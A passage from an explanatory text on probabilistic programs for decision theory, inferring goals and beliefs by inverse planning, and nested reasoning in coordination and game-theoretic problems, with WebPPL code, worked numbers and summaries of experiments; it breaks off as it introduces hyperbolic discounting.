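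One of these problems also involves a common effect. On Muggsy's planet, one gene makes people more likely to smoke, a separate gene makes them more likely to get lung cancer, and both cause shortness. Muggsy is short, would find smoking unpleasant and would hate to get cancer. Abstaining is evidence that he lacks the smoking gene, which makes it more likely that he is short because of the cancer gene.

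Stern gives no numbers, so this example assumes that each gene is present half the time, that people are short exactly when they have at least one, and that smoking lowers Muggsy's utility by 1. The other numbers are the same as before. Conditioning on the action gives smoking an expected utility of −545 and abstaining −767, so Muggsy smokes under evidential decision theory even though he dislikes it. Under causal decision theory, which sets the action from outside, smoking gets −634 and abstaining −633, so he abstains. Without the line that conditions on his shortness, abstaining is better by 1 under both theories.

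The tickle defence also applies if the smoking gene causes people to smoke by making them like it. Muggsy already knows that he would find smoking unpleasant, so abstaining gives him no further evidence about the gene, and the evidential calculation also favours abstaining. If the gene causes smoking in some other way, he is in the same position as the impulsive smoker.

Setting the action from outside is not always enough. Stern describes a case by Nevin Climenhaga in which a burglar will break into one of 1,000 houses, chosen at random, and knock down its door if he has to. An infallible crystal ball shows the agent that her front door will be down tomorrow. She could kick it down herself, which would hurt a little. Should she? With a cost of 1 for the kick and 1,000 for a burglary, and no other way for the door to fall, the program is:

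```
var fallenDoor = function(kick) {
  return expectation(Infer(function() {
    var burgled = flip(0.001)
    var doorDown = burgled || kick
    condition(doorDown)
    return (kick ? -1 : 0) - (burgled ? 1000 : 0)
  }))
}
```

The program takes the kick as an argument but still assigns −2 to kicking and −1,000 to refraining. If she doesn't kick, only the burglar can have brought the door down. The kick has no influence on which house the burglar picks, so the correlation between them should be irrelevant under CDT. It affects the result because the program conditions on the door being down, which is an effect of the action.

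Stern fixes this by treating the evidence as an intervention too. The programmer replaces the line for `doorDown` with `var doorDown = true`, as though something unrelated to the kick or the burglar had broken the door. Kicking is then worth −2 and refraining −1, so the agent leaves the door alone. The same change works on the Newcomb program that conditions on a correct prediction. If the programmer sets the agreement to true by intervention, the prediction is no longer correlated with the action, and taking both boxes is better by 1.

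Stern justifies this with an idea from Frank Ramsey, who held that from an agent's own point of view, her present choice is irrelevant to any past event. Stern extends the idea to anything she already has evidence about, including a future event that a crystal ball has shown her. While she deliberates, she should set aside the possibility that the door is down because she kicked it. He does not claim that she should believe this possibility is false, since as far as she knows, her kick may be what brings the door down.

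The drawback is that the agent now chooses using probabilities that she does not accept as her beliefs. Stern acknowledges that his method departs from the ordinary Bayesian rule of conditioning on one's evidence, and suggests that this might be the start of an argument against CDT. He takes no position on whether she should kick the door.

The repair can also be useful without a crystal ball. Suppose someone reads that smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and that a certain gene also blackens the lungs but protects against cancer. A scan then shows that her lungs are already black. If her model has a single variable for the state of the lungs, placed after the decision to smoke, conditioning on black lungs makes abstaining count as evidence that she has the protective gene. But her lungs were black before she made this decision, so whether she smokes now is not evidence about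 what blackened them. Setting the variable to black from outside gives the right answer, as would adding a separate variable for the present state of her lungs.

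## Inferring goals and beliefs from another agent's choices

An observer can treat an agent's action as evidence, though philosophers disagree about whether the agent herself should. If Sally presses a button on the vending machine, an observer who knows roughly how she chooses can work out what she probably wants. This is called inverse planning, and a program does it by placing `chooseAction` inside a second inference.

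Suppose that button a still gives a bagel 90% of the time, but button b is broken and gives either food half the time. The observer starts with no idea which food Sally wants, and then sees her press b:

```
var brokenMachine = function(state, button) {
  return flip(button === 'a' ? 0.9 : 0.5) ? 'bagel' : 'cookie'
}

Infer(function() {
  var goal = uniformDraw(['bagel', 'cookie'])
  var wantsGoal = function(food) { return food === goal }
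  var sally = chooseAction('start', brokenMachine, wantsGoal)
  observe(sally, 'b')
  return goal
})
```

For each goal that the outer program draws, the `Infer` inside `chooseAction` works out how likely Sally would be to press b.

| Goal | Prior | Success with a | Success with b | Chance that Sally presses b | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie | 50% | 10% | 50% | 0.5 / 0.6 = 83% | 70% |
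| Bagel | 50% | 90% | 50% | 0.5 / 1.4 = 36% | 30% |

Button b delivers both foods equally often, but pressing it still suggests that Sally wants a cookie. This is because the denominators add up the chances of success over both buttons. Button a is a good way to get a bagel, so Sally would probably have pressed it if she had wanted one.

This result requires the inner `Infer`. A flat program would sample the goal, the button and the food together, and condition on Sally pressing b and getting what she wanted. It would give each goal a probability of 50%, because b succeeds equally often for both and the program never compares b with a.

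The evidence is stronger if Sally is more decisive. If `chooseAction` conditions on two successes instead of one, the probability that she wants a cookie rises to 80%, and with three to 87%. If both buttons gave a cookie 90% of the time, pressing b would be no evidence, since Sally would choose at random whatever she wanted.

An observer can also learn a lasting preference from repeated choices. Suppose Sally wants a cookie with the same fixed probability on each visit, and the observer initially thinks every value of that probability equally likely. With the machine as it was before b broke, seeing her press b once raises the observer's estimate of the chance that she will want a cookie next time from 50% to 63%, and seeing her press it on three visits raises it to 78%. If she had announced on all three visits that she wanted a cookie, the estimate would be 80%, so the observer learns almost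 as much from her choices as from being told her goals.

### What the observer doesn't know and what Sally doesn't know

So far, both the observer and Sally know how the machine works. Suppose instead that somebody may have swapped the buttons. With the normal wiring, b gives a cookie 90% of the time and a gives one 10% of the time. With the swapped wiring, these probabilities are reversed. The observer thinks each wiring is equally likely. Sally has said that she wants a cookie, and she presses b. What should the observer conclude about the wiring?

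The answer depends on whether Sally knows the wiring, which the programmer represents by where the program draws it. In the code below, `wiredMachine(swapped)` returns a transition function for the given wiring:

```
var wantsCookie = function(food) { return food === 'cookie' }

var sallyKnows = Infer(function() {
  var swapped = flip(0.5)
  observe(chooseAction('start', wiredMachine(swapped), wantsCookie), 'b')
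  return swapped
})

var sallyIsIgnorant = Infer(function() {
  var swapped = flip(0.5)
  var sally = Infer(function() {
    var guess = flip(0.5)
    var candidate = sample(actionPrior)
    condition(wantsCookie(wiredMachine(guess)('start', candidate)))
    return candidate
  })
  observe(sally, 'b')
  return swapped
})
```

In `sallyKnows`, the program draws the wiring outside Sally's inference and passes it in, so Sally knows the wiring but the observer doesn't. She presses b 90% of the time with the normal wiring and 10% of the time with the swapped one. Seeing her press b therefore makes the observer 90% sure that the wiring is normal, without seeing the machine deliver anything.

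In `sallyIsIgnorant`, Sally's inference makes its own draw of the wiring and averages over both possibilities. Each button then has a 50% chance of giving her a cookie, so she chooses at random and the observer learns nothing about the wiring.

To represent a false belief, the programmer gives Sally a version of the machine that may differ from the real one. Suppose the observer knows that the wiring is normal, hears Sally say that she wants a cookie, and sees her press a. If the observer initially thinks that she is equally likely to know the wiring, to have no idea, or to believe that the buttons are swapped, the probabilities become:

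| Sally's belief | Chance that she presses a | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| The wiring is normal | 10% | 7% |
| Either wiring is equally likely | 50% | 33% |
| The buttons are swapped | 90% | 60% |

The program can separate Sally's beliefs about the machine from how it actually works because it uses her beliefs to explain her choice and the real machine to predict which food comes out.

If Sally hadn't said what she wanted, the observer couldn't be sure whether she wanted a bagel and understood the machine, or wanted a cookie and had the buttons the wrong way round. An observer who thinks she has a 90% chance of being right about the wiring puts the probability that she wants a cookie at 18%. If she is as likely to be wrong as right, her button press is no evidence of what she wants. An observer can learn about an agent's goals only by assuming something about its beliefs, and vice versa.

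### Evidence from people

In *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum tested whether people infer goals in this way. They told participants that they would watch intelligent aliens moving through a simple maze. In the first experiment, 16 people watched animations that paused partway, then rated how likely the alien was to be heading for each of three marked goals. The 99 animations varied the route, the position of one goal, and whether a wall in the middle of the maze had a gap in it.

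The models treated the alien as a softmax planner penalized for every move, and inverted the planner to get a probability for each goal. In one model the alien had a single fixed goal, in another it could change its goal along the way, and in a third it could make a stop before its final goal. Baker and colleagues also tested a rule of thumb that the alien is heading for whatever it last moved towards.

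A second experiment showed 16 people the whole path and asked them what the alien had had in mind at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people saw complete paths and predicted which of two routes the alien would take from a new starting point. The table shows the correlation between each model and the average ratings, with cross-validation to allow for the models' adjustable parameters:

| Assumption about the alien | Goal so far | Earlier goal | Future route |
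|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Can make a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Heading for whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The gap in the wall works like Sally's other button. When an alien went around a solid wall, people judged goals A and B, in the upper and lower corners, about equally likely. When the wall had a gap and the alien took the same route, they judged B less likely, because an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap.

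The overall correlations are weaker evidence for inverse planning than they seem, because the rule of thumb reached 0.96 in the first experiment and made similar predictions on most trials. Trials were more informative when the alien's latest moves fitted A and B equally well but its whole path did not. When the alien had gone around the wall instead of through the gap, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B. The inverse planning models also favoured A, while the rule of thumb rated the two nearly equal.

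The results also call for caution because the participants were small groups from MIT's subject pool who had been told that the shapes were intelligent. A different model fitted best in the third experiment than in the other two. Baker and colleagues conclude that people use different ideas of a goal in different situations. This is plausible, but it makes the general theory harder to refute. The models also assumed that the alien knew the whole maze, so the experiments did not test inferences about beliefs.

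Jern and Kemp studied inferences about knowledge as well as goals. They represent an observer's model of another person as a decision network, also called an influence diagram, which is the kind of model Cooper converted into belief networks. An ordinary belief network would need a table of how often people with each goal take each action, whereas a decision network derives these probabilities from the assumption that people choose in order to achieve their goals. Jern and Kemp (2011), in *Capturing mental state reasoning with influence diagrams*, found that their account predicted people's judgments better than several alternatives in two experiments on what another person knows or values. Jern and Kemp (2015), in *A decision network account of reasoning about other people's choices*, reported the same advantage in four more experiments, one on predicting choices and three on inferring goals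 and knowledge.

The theory also predicts that some choices are better evidence of a preference than others. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017), participants ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular item. Their rankings agreed with those of an inverted choice model. For example, suppose an observer thinks an apple is equally likely to be worth 2 or 0 to someone, and that every other fruit is worth 0 to her. If she picks the apple over one other fruit, a softmax model with α = 1 gives a 64% chance that she likes apples, compared with 78% if she picks it over five others.

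People may treat goals and beliefs somewhat differently. Jern, Derrow-Pinion and Piergiovanni asked people to rate or produce explanations of someone's behaviour. When the explanations differed in what the person liked, participants favoured simple explanations as well as those that made the behaviour rational. When the explanations differed in what the person knew, simplicity no longer seemed to matter. A model that uses the same kind of prior for goals and beliefs would miss this difference.

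Observers can infer several things from a single choice. In *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, participants read about players on a game show who could cooperate with a partner or try to take all the money. They inferred from one decision to cooperate that the player probably cared less about money and more about not coming out unfairly ahead. Inverting a model of the players produced very similar inferences.

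### Assuming the wrong decision rule

Inverse planning can reach badly wrong conclusions if the observer misunderstands how the agent chooses. Suppose an observer in the smoking lesion problem wants to know whether Ann likes smoking. Smoking is worth 1 to the half of the population who like it and −1 to the half who don't. Ann turns down a cigarette five times.

The observer assumes that the agent is a softmax planner with α = 1 who follows causal decision theory. Since smoking doesn't cause cancer in this example, such a planner would refuse each cigarette 73% of the time if she disliked smoking and 27% of the time if she liked it. Five refusals make the odds e⁵ to 1, or about 148 to 1, that she dislikes it, so the observer is 99.3% sure.

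But suppose Ann follows EDT and conditions on the population's smoking rates, as the `lesion` program did. She then values abstaining 479 points above smoking if she likes smoking and 481 points above it if she doesn't, so she refuses every time in either case. Her refusals are no evidence about her tastes, and the probability that she likes smoking should stay at 50%. More data makes the observer's error worse, since ten refusals would leave the observer 99.995% sure that she doesn't like smoking.

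The observer can reduce the problem by treating the decision rule as unknown too. If the outer program picks EDT or CDT as Ann's rule with equal probability, then after five refusals the observer infers a 55% chance that she dislikes smoking and a 90% chance that she follows EDT. This works only if the list of possible rules includes the one Ann uses.

Baker and colleagues found a related effect in their first experiment. The fixed-goal model could explain detours only as noise, so it fitted people's judgments best at α = 0.5, while the model with changing goals fitted best at α = 2. An observer who doesn't consider the real reason for someone's behaviour may conclude that the person is erratic.

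### Languages for modelling minds

Psychologists call the ability to attribute goals and beliefs to others a theory of mind. In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) propose that a theory of mind resembles a specialised programming language. Their example is memo, a probabilistic language in which statements such as `chooses`, `knows` and `thinks` each belong to a named agent.

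WebPPL doesn't track which agent each variable belongs to, which makes some mistakes easy. Chandra and colleagues give the example of Zoe, who wants to meet Ali at a bar but doesn't know which one he will choose. A programmer might draw both people's choices in one program and apply a factor of 10 if they match. If there are two bars and Ali goes to the first 55% of the time, this program gives a 99.995% chance that they meet, because the factor changes Ali's choice as well as Zoe's, just as the flat program changed the hiker's chance of crossing the ice. If Zoe is instead a softmax planner with α = 1 who uses expected utility, the chance is about 52%. In memo, `chooses` marks the bar as Zoe's choice and `thinks` marks Ali's bar as her belief. The compiler rejects a program in which her choice depends directly on Ali's bar without averaging over her uncertainty.

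Using `knows` corresponds to passing Sally the real machine, and using `thinks` corresponds to passing her a version of her own. Chandra and colleagues apply this distinction to a standard test in which a child sees that a candy box contains a pencil, then predicts what a friend outside the room will expect to find. With `thinks`, the program gives the friend a separate belief about the box, and the prediction is candy. Without `thinks`, the closest program that runs gives the friend the child's own knowledge, so the prediction is a pencil, the usual answer from three-year-olds. This explanation fits a result that was already known, and it assumes that young children fail the test because they cannot represent false beliefs.

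Someone still has to write the program for each new situation. According to Chandra and colleagues, *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) uses a large language model to recall the relevant facts and write a probabilistic program, which a separate inference engine then runs. They report that the resulting predictions resembled people's in a range of situations, including sporting events. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (2025) and *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) also combine language models with models of rational agents.

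Chandra and colleagues built a small system by giving the language model DeepSeek v4 a short prompt and memo's manual. In their main example, Travis lives in San Diego and wants to visit Rachel, who studies at one of the University of California's campuses. He looks up which one and buys a plane ticket. The question is whether he thinks she studies at Irvine. The language model listed nine campuses, made a table rating driving, taking the train and flying to each, and wrote a memo program that inferred the campus from the choice to fly. With this table and α = 1, the probability of Irvine falls from 11% to about 0.06%, and Berkeley becomes the most likely campus, at 27%.

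They present this as a proof of concept, with worked examples but no benchmark scores. Some of the output also needs checking. Asked to compare two driving times, the system correctly wrote ordinary Python instead of memo, but the code printed in the paper would crash because it compares two undefined variables. In the Travis example, memo does the inference correctly from its inputs, but the utilities are the language model's guesses. If they misrepresent how Travis feels about flying, the program can give high probability to the wrong answer about where Rachel studies, as the observer did about Ann.

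## Agents that reason about each other

In the last section, the observer reasoned about Sally, who did not reason about the observer. When two people want to meet, or one wants to avoid the other, each has to predict the other's choice, which depends on the other's prediction of hers. Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2014), in *Reasoning about reasoning by nested conditioning*, model this by placing each person's inference inside the other's. In his doctoral thesis, *Modeling cognition with probabilistic programs*, Stuhlmüller argues that such cases need a language that can represent conditioning inside a model, whereas earlier formalisms could only apply conditioning to a model.

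### Two people and two bars

Their coordination game goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. As Corpora Lab's *Reasoning about Reasoning* tells it, he asked students where they would go if they had to meet in New York on a given date and could not talk to each other first. Most of them chose Grand Central Station at noon. The simplified game has two people, Alice and Bob, and two bars. Both have a slight habit of going to the first bar, which here gets a prior probability of 55%. In WebPPL:

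```
var habit = function() { return flip(0.55) ? 'first' : 'second' }

var alice = function(depth) {
  return Infer(function() {
    var mine = habit()
    condition(depth === 0 ? true
                          : mine === sample(bob(depth - 1)))
    return mine
  })
}
```

The function `bob` is the same with the names exchanged. At depth 0 Alice follows her habit. At depth 1 she conditions on matching a Bob who follows his own habit, and so on.

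If the odds that Bob goes to the first bar are o, the runs in which Alice matches him there have weight proportional to 11o, and the runs in which she matches him at the second bar have weight proportional to 9. Each level therefore multiplies the odds by 11/9, and after n levels they are (11/9)^(n+1). The first level is the calculation that Tolpin and Dobkin criticised, which gave Alice 60%.

| Levels | Alice goes to the first bar | They meet, if both reason this far |
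|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0% | 50.5% |
| 1 | 59.9% | 52.0% |
| 2 | 64.6% | 54.3% |
| 5 | 76.9% | 64.5% |
| 10 | 90.1% | 82.1% |
| 20 | 98.5% | 97.1% |

A weak shared habit can therefore become near-certain agreement, but only after many levels of reasoning. With a habit of 51%, Alice would need 54 levels to reach 90%. She needs far fewer when one option is much more popular than each of the others. If 10% of people would think of Grand Central Station first and 1% would think of each of 90 other places, one level of reasoning raises the station's probability to 53% and a second raises it to 92%.

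The depth counter does not always count levels in this way. Kjellerstrand's *Schelling coordination game in Racket Gamble* ports an older Church program that uses a habit of 60% and lowers the counter only once for Alice and Bob together. A depth of 1 is then two levels, which should give 77.1%, and his 1,000 samples gave 77.3%. His Picat version, *Schelling coordination game in Picat*, gives 88.5% at a depth of 2, where the exact figure is 88.4%.

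Corpora Lab replaces the counter with random stopping. Alice always simulates Bob, while Bob simulates Alice with probability 20% and otherwise follows his habit. Alice then goes to the favoured place 61% of the time, and the two meet 51% of the time, hardly more than the 50.5% they would reach without simulating each other. The gain is small partly because Bob's program draws whether to simulate Alice in the same inference that conditions on matching her. About half of the runs in which he simulates her fail that condition, so he simulates her in only 11% of the runs that remain.

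### Board games and blue eyes

Chen and Chang (2019) go through two more of the paper's examples in a set of slides that shares its title, *Reasoning about reasoning by nested conditioning*. One is a general program for games in which two players take turns, such as tic-tac-toe. Each player chooses a move by simulating the other's reply, which is itself chosen by simulating the move after that. This recursion always ends in tic-tac-toe because a game lasts at most nine moves. The program describes the game separately from the players, so a programmer can swap in a player with different habits, or one who tries to mislead the opponent. Chen and Chang note that the method would not scale to Go.

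The other example is a puzzle about an island where people can see everyone's eyes but their own and may not discuss eye colour. Anyone who works out her own eye colour must announce it at noon the next day. A visitor tells the whole island that at least one of them has blue eyes. If only one islander has blue eyes, she sees no others and announces the next day. If two do, each sees one other blue-eyed person and, when that person doesn't announce the next day, concludes that her own eyes are blue too. Each additional blue-eyed islander delays the announcements by a day.

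In a program, each islander infers her eye colour by simulating how the others would have inferred theirs. Writing the puzzle this way makes its assumptions easy to change. Chen and Chang say that one more line of code covers a version in which islanders announce by raising a hand, and 10% of the time raise it by accident.

An island with two people, Ann and Ben, shows what this line does. Both have blue eyes, and Ann starts out 50% sure that hers are blue. If her eyes were brown, Ben would know his own eye colour at once and raise his hand. If he keeps it down, she can still be certain that hers are blue. But if he raises it by accident, she wrongly becomes 91% sure that hers are brown, because he would be certain to raise it if they were brown and has only a 10% chance of raising it if they are blue.

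### A teacher with two dice

In the bar game, both people gain if they make the same choice. *Probabilistic Models of Cognition* has an example in which the two have different roles. A teacher draws one of two weighted dice, A or B, and has to tell a learner which it is, but may only show one face of the die. The teacher picks a face that would lead the learner to the right die, and the learner infers the die from the fact that the teacher picked that face:

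```
var teacher = function(die, depth) {
  return Infer(function() {
    var side = uniformDraw(['red', 'green', 'blue'])
    condition(die === sample(learner(side, depth)))
    return side
  })
}

var learner = function(side, depth) {
  return Infer(function() {
    var die = uniformDraw(['A', 'B'])
    condition(side === (depth === 0 ? roll(die)
                                    : sample(teacher(die, depth - 1))))
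    return die
  })
}
```

At depth 0, the learner assumes that the teacher rolled the die and showed whatever came up. Die A never lands on red. It lands on green 20% of the time and on blue 80%, while the figures for die B are 10% red, 30% green and 60% blue. The learner at depth 1 depends on the teacher, who depends on the learner at depth 0:

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner at depth 0 believes in B | 100% | 60% | 43% |
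| Teacher with die A shows this side | 0% | 41% | 59% |
| Teacher with die B shows this side | 49% | 30% | 21% |
| Learner at depth 1 believes in B | 100% | 42% | 26% |

The first row depends only on the dice, so its value for green is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. The teacher's probability of showing a side is the learner's belief in the right die given that side, divided by the sum of these beliefs over all sides. With die B the beliefs are 1, 0.6 and 0.43, so the teacher shows green with probability 0.6 / 2.03, or 30%. With die A they are 0, 0.4 and 0.57, so the probability of green is 0.4 / 0.97, or 41%. After seeing green, the learner at depth 1 therefore gives B a probability of 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.41).

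Green is therefore evidence for B if it came from a roll, but evidence for A if a teacher chose to show it, because a teacher with die B would probably have shown red. Deeper recursion strengthens the evidence for A only a little. The learner's probability for B is 36% at depth 2 and 34% at depth 3, and it settles at about 31%.

The textbook reports that Shafto, Goodman and Frank tested this model in 2012 with simple teaching games. People drew such inferences only when they thought the examples came from a helpful teacher.

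Speakers and listeners work in the same way. A speaker chooses a sentence that would lead the listener to the true state of the world, and the listener infers the state from the speaker's choice. The listener at depth 0 gives the words their initial meaning by conditioning on the sentence being literally true. Suppose there are three plants, any number of which may have sprouted, and the speaker can say that all, some or none have. "Some" is literally true of one, two or three plants, so the listener at depth 0 gives three plants a probability of 1/3. A speaker who knew that all three had sprouted would say "all" 75% of the time, whereas a speaker who knew that only one or two had sprouted could only say "some". The listener at depth 1 therefore gives three plants a probability of 1/9 on hearing "some", which matches the way people hear "some" as "some but not all".

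### Levels and equilibria

Economists call reasoning with a depth bound level-k reasoning. A level-0 player chooses by some simple rule without thinking about anyone else, a level-1 player chooses the best response to level-0 players, a level-2 player responds to level-1 players, and so on. In a nested-inference program, the depth counter corresponds to k and the action prior to level 0, but a softmax player responds noisily instead of always choosing the best response.

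One standard test is a game in which everyone names a number from 0 to 100 and the person closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players average 50, the best guess is 33 for a level-1 player, 22 for level 2 and 15 for level 3. A player who expected everyone to reason without limit would guess 0. These predictions depend on what level 0 does, which the programmer has to choose. *Recursive Beliefs*, a programming tutorial, models a population choosing numbers in memo, first with every number equally likely and then with choices that follow a bell curve centred on 50. Both versions average about 50, so they lead to the same guesses at the higher levels. A model with a single depth cannot describe a crowd, because it predicts that everyone guesses about the same number.

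The other option is a fixed point, a pair of choice distributions in which each player responds to the other's actual choices. If the players are softmax planners, economists call this a quantal response equilibrium. The players make mistakes, but each correctly predicts how often the other does. Level-k players each assume that the other reasons one level below them, so two players at the same level are both wrong about each other.

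In the bar game, the result depends on the choice rule. Conditioning on a match makes an action's utility the logarithm of its chance of success. With that utility the odds keep growing, so the only fixed points are certainty about one bar or the other. If Alice and Bob are instead softmax planners who each get 1 for meeting, the probability of going to the first bar stops rising at 59.8% when α = 1. When α = 5 it reaches 99.4%, but there is also a second equilibrium in which both go to the second bar 99.1% of the time. The recursion finds the first equilibrium because it starts from the habit, so it is also a theory of which equilibrium people will pick. The recursion may also never settle, as happened with the merchant who tried to avoid Death.

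### A Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. Both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player 0. Defecting pays better whatever the other player does, yet both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The softmax version is:

```
var score = function(mine, theirs) {
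  return mine === 'cooperate' ? (theirs === 'cooperate' ? 3 : 0)
                              : (theirs === 'cooperate' ? 5 : 1)
}

var player = function(depth) {
  return Infer(function() {
    var mine = uniformDraw(['cooperate', 'defect'])
    var eu = expectation(Infer(function() {
      var theirs = depth === 0 ? uniformDraw(['cooperate', 'defect'])
                               : sample(player(depth - 1))
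      return score(mine, theirs)
    }))
    factor(alpha * eu)
    return mine
  })
}
```

The inner `Infer` turns the other player's choice into a distribution so the program can average over it. Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2012) point out in *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Inference in Recursive Probabilistic Programs* that softmax choice does not translate directly into a language that can only draw samples, and seems to need an extra construct like this.

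If the other player cooperates with probability c, cooperating is worth 3c and defecting is worth 5c + (1 − c), or 1 + 4c. The difference is 1 + c in favour of defecting, so the softmax rule gives cooperation a probability of

1 / (1 + exp(α × (1 + c))).

At α = 1, the player at depth 0 expects c to be one half and cooperates 18% of the time. The player at depth 1 cooperates 23% of the time. The rate changes little at greater depths and settles at 22.7%, which is the quantal response equilibrium.

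Suppose the other player is a twin whose choice comes from the same random draw, as with the predictor that looked up the agent's stored choice. The programmer replaces the line for `theirs` with `var theirs = mine`. The players then get either 3 each or 1 each, and the odds of cooperating are e³ to e, a probability of 88%.

| Program | Cooperates at α = 1 | Average payoff | Cooperates at α = 5 | Average payoff |
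|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate draws | 22.7% | 1.63 | 0.6% | 1.02 |
| Shared draw | 88.1% | 2.76 | 99.995% | 3.00 |

Choosing more precisely lowers the payoff of players with separate draws and raises that of the twins. As with the predictor, running identical code is not enough to make one player's choice evidence about the other's. The evidence need not be perfect, though. If the other player makes the same choice with probability r, the expected payoff is 3r for cooperating and 5 − 4r for defecting, so an evidential agent cooperates more often than not once r is above 5/7, or about 71%. A CDT agent would defect even against her twin, for the same reason she takes both boxes.

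### A chase through Bremen

These games involve a single decision among two or three options. *Nested Reasoning About Autonomous Agents Using Probabilistic Programs* (Seaman, van de Meent and Wingate, 2018) applies nested reasoning to a longer task, in which a chaser tries to catch sight of a runner in a simulated version of Bremen. The chaser has a 45-degree field of view, and buildings block it. The runner travels between two of ten locations, and the chaser doesn't know which two. The runner knows where the chaser is at each moment but not where the chaser will go next. A random path planner proposes routes for both.

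The program has three nested models of a mind. In the innermost, a naive chaser picks a destination at random and heads for it. The runner imagines such a chaser and favours routes that keep out of its sight. The outermost chaser imagines such runners and favours routes that would keep them in view. It takes one step and plans again.

Seaman and colleagues compared this full model with simpler ones. Some runners were naive and took any route from the planner. Some chasers expected a naive runner. Each of the four pairings ran 50 times, and the table gives the share of runs in which the chaser detected the runner:

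| | Naive runner | Evasive runner |
|---|---|---|
| Chaser who expects a naive runner | 98% | 36% |
| Chaser who expects an evasive runner | 98% | 56% |

Most short routes cross the city centre, so a chaser who expects a naive runner waits there and nearly always succeeds. An evasive runner avoids the centre, and the detection rate drops to 36%. A chaser who expects this searches the edges and alleys, which raises the rate to 56%.

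The drop from 98% to 36% is far too large to be chance. The recovery to 56% is less certain, because 28 detections against 18 is a gap of only about two standard errors. The more sophisticated chaser lost nothing against a naive runner, although in many games assuming too clever an opponent is as bad as assuming too simple a one. In one run that Seaman and colleagues illustrate, this chaser considered two places where the runner might be and still gave more weight to the right one.

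The experiment did not include a runner that reasoned one level further and anticipated the more sophisticated chaser. In the last pairing, the chaser modeled the runner correctly but the runner modeled the chaser incorrectly, so the results do not show who would gain if both kept adding levels.

Seaman and colleagues state that the program weights a chaser's route by the average of exp(α × time in view) over imagined runners, instead of averaging the time first. This outcome weighting makes the chaser optimistic. At α = 1, a route with a 10% chance of eight steps in view, and otherwise none, would get more weight than one certain to give three. The runner is optimistic too, and would prefer an even chance of ten steps in view or none to the certainty of one. Tolpin and Dobkin's objection to the planners in their thief and sheriff example therefore also applies here. This objection doesn't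 undermine the detection rates, which came from simulated chases, but a chaser who averaged first might have done better.

### Do people stop at a fixed depth?

A programmer needs a depth bound to make the recursion stop, but the bound may also reflect a real limit on how people reason, since their patience is limited. There is some evidence for this. Level-k models often predict people's first attempts at an unfamiliar game better than equilibrium models do, and people seem to lose track of who thinks what after a few levels.

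But it is hard to infer how deeply someone reasons from their choices. In the bar game, n levels of reasoning give Alice odds of (11/9) to the power n + 1. She has the same odds if she takes Bob's 55% habit as given, without simulating his reasoning, and conditions on n independent meetings. Conditioning on n successes is the softmax rule with α = n, so Alice would choose the same way with ten levels of reasoning as with a strong wish to meet Bob and no thought about his reasoning. A stronger habit can have the same effect as deeper reasoning. Schelling's result fits two levels with a 10% habit, or no levels with a habit of more than one half.

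An experimenter could separate the first two explanations by giving Alice and Bob different habits. If Bob habitually goes to the first bar 45% of the time and both know it, an Alice who reasons recursively goes there 50% of the time at odd levels and 55% at even ones. With α = 10 and no recursion, she goes there 14% of the time. The teaching experiments can't determine the depth of recursion because they compare a learner who thinks about the teacher with one who doesn't. Telling depths 1, 2 and 3 apart would take many participants, since the predictions are 42%, 36% and 34%.

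The islanders raise a different difficulty. If two or more of them have blue eyes, everyone can already see that someone does before the visitor speaks. The announcement matters because it makes the fact common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. With 100 blue-eyed islanders, the program needs 99 nested simulations to reach the right conclusion, and with any smaller bound it never does. A person who hears the puzzle explained can see why the answer is day 100 by noticing that each case follows from the one before, surely without simulating 99 minds. Similarly, someone who thinks of Grand Central Station may recognise it as the obvious place without simulating anyone.

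This suggests that the bound describes how a program computes more than how a person thinks. The bound also makes every thinker reason perfectly to some depth and not at all beyond it, which seems an odd way to model a limited mind.

In *Theory of mind and bounded rationality without interpretive overhead*, Shan and Kiselyov represent a rational agent as a probabilistic program and a boundedly rational agent as approximate inference on that program. An agent who draws only a few samples may miss possibilities that a more careful one would find. Approximate inference is also a probabilistic program, so one agent can reason about another's approximations.

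One example is a driver who wants to bribe a police officer without saying so outright. Small random logic puzzles stand in for sentences, and each solution is a reading that is either innocent or a bribe. The officer draws five samples to look for readings. If he finds only bribe readings, half the time he is corrupt and takes the bribe, and otherwise the case goes to court. The court draws 20 samples and lets the driver off with a ticket if it finds an innocent reading. The driver likes an accepted bribe best, settles for a ticket 80% of the time and rules out a conviction.

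The best sentence for this purpose has an innocent reading that the officer misses and the court finds. With exact inference no such sentence could exist, because the officer and the court would always find the same readings. In the simulation, a driver who did not intend a bribe produced an ambiguous sentence 21% of the time, and a bribing driver did so 30% of the time. The difference is modest, and each figure comes from 1,000 samples, many of which the program discarded. The bribing driver produced a sentence with no innocent reading 52% of the time. Half of the officers in this model are corrupt, so offering a bribe openly is often worth the risk.

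Limiting samples does not remove the need for a depth bound, because the driver still models the officer and the court, and neither of them models him. But it does give experimenters a second thing to measure. They could vary how long people have to think while keeping the number of agents in the problem the same, and a depth bound alone does not predict the effect of that change.

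## Planners whose preferences change over time

An agent who acts more than once has to predict her own later actions, as well as those of the people she deals with. The hiker on the icy path predicted hers correctly because she chose by the same rule at every step, but people often don't choose so consistently. Someone who sets an early alarm at night may want to sleep in when it rings, and she may know this as she sets it.

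### Why a nearby temptation wins

The usual model of this pattern is hyperbolic discounting. A reward with utility u that is d steps away has a present value of

u / (1 + kd),

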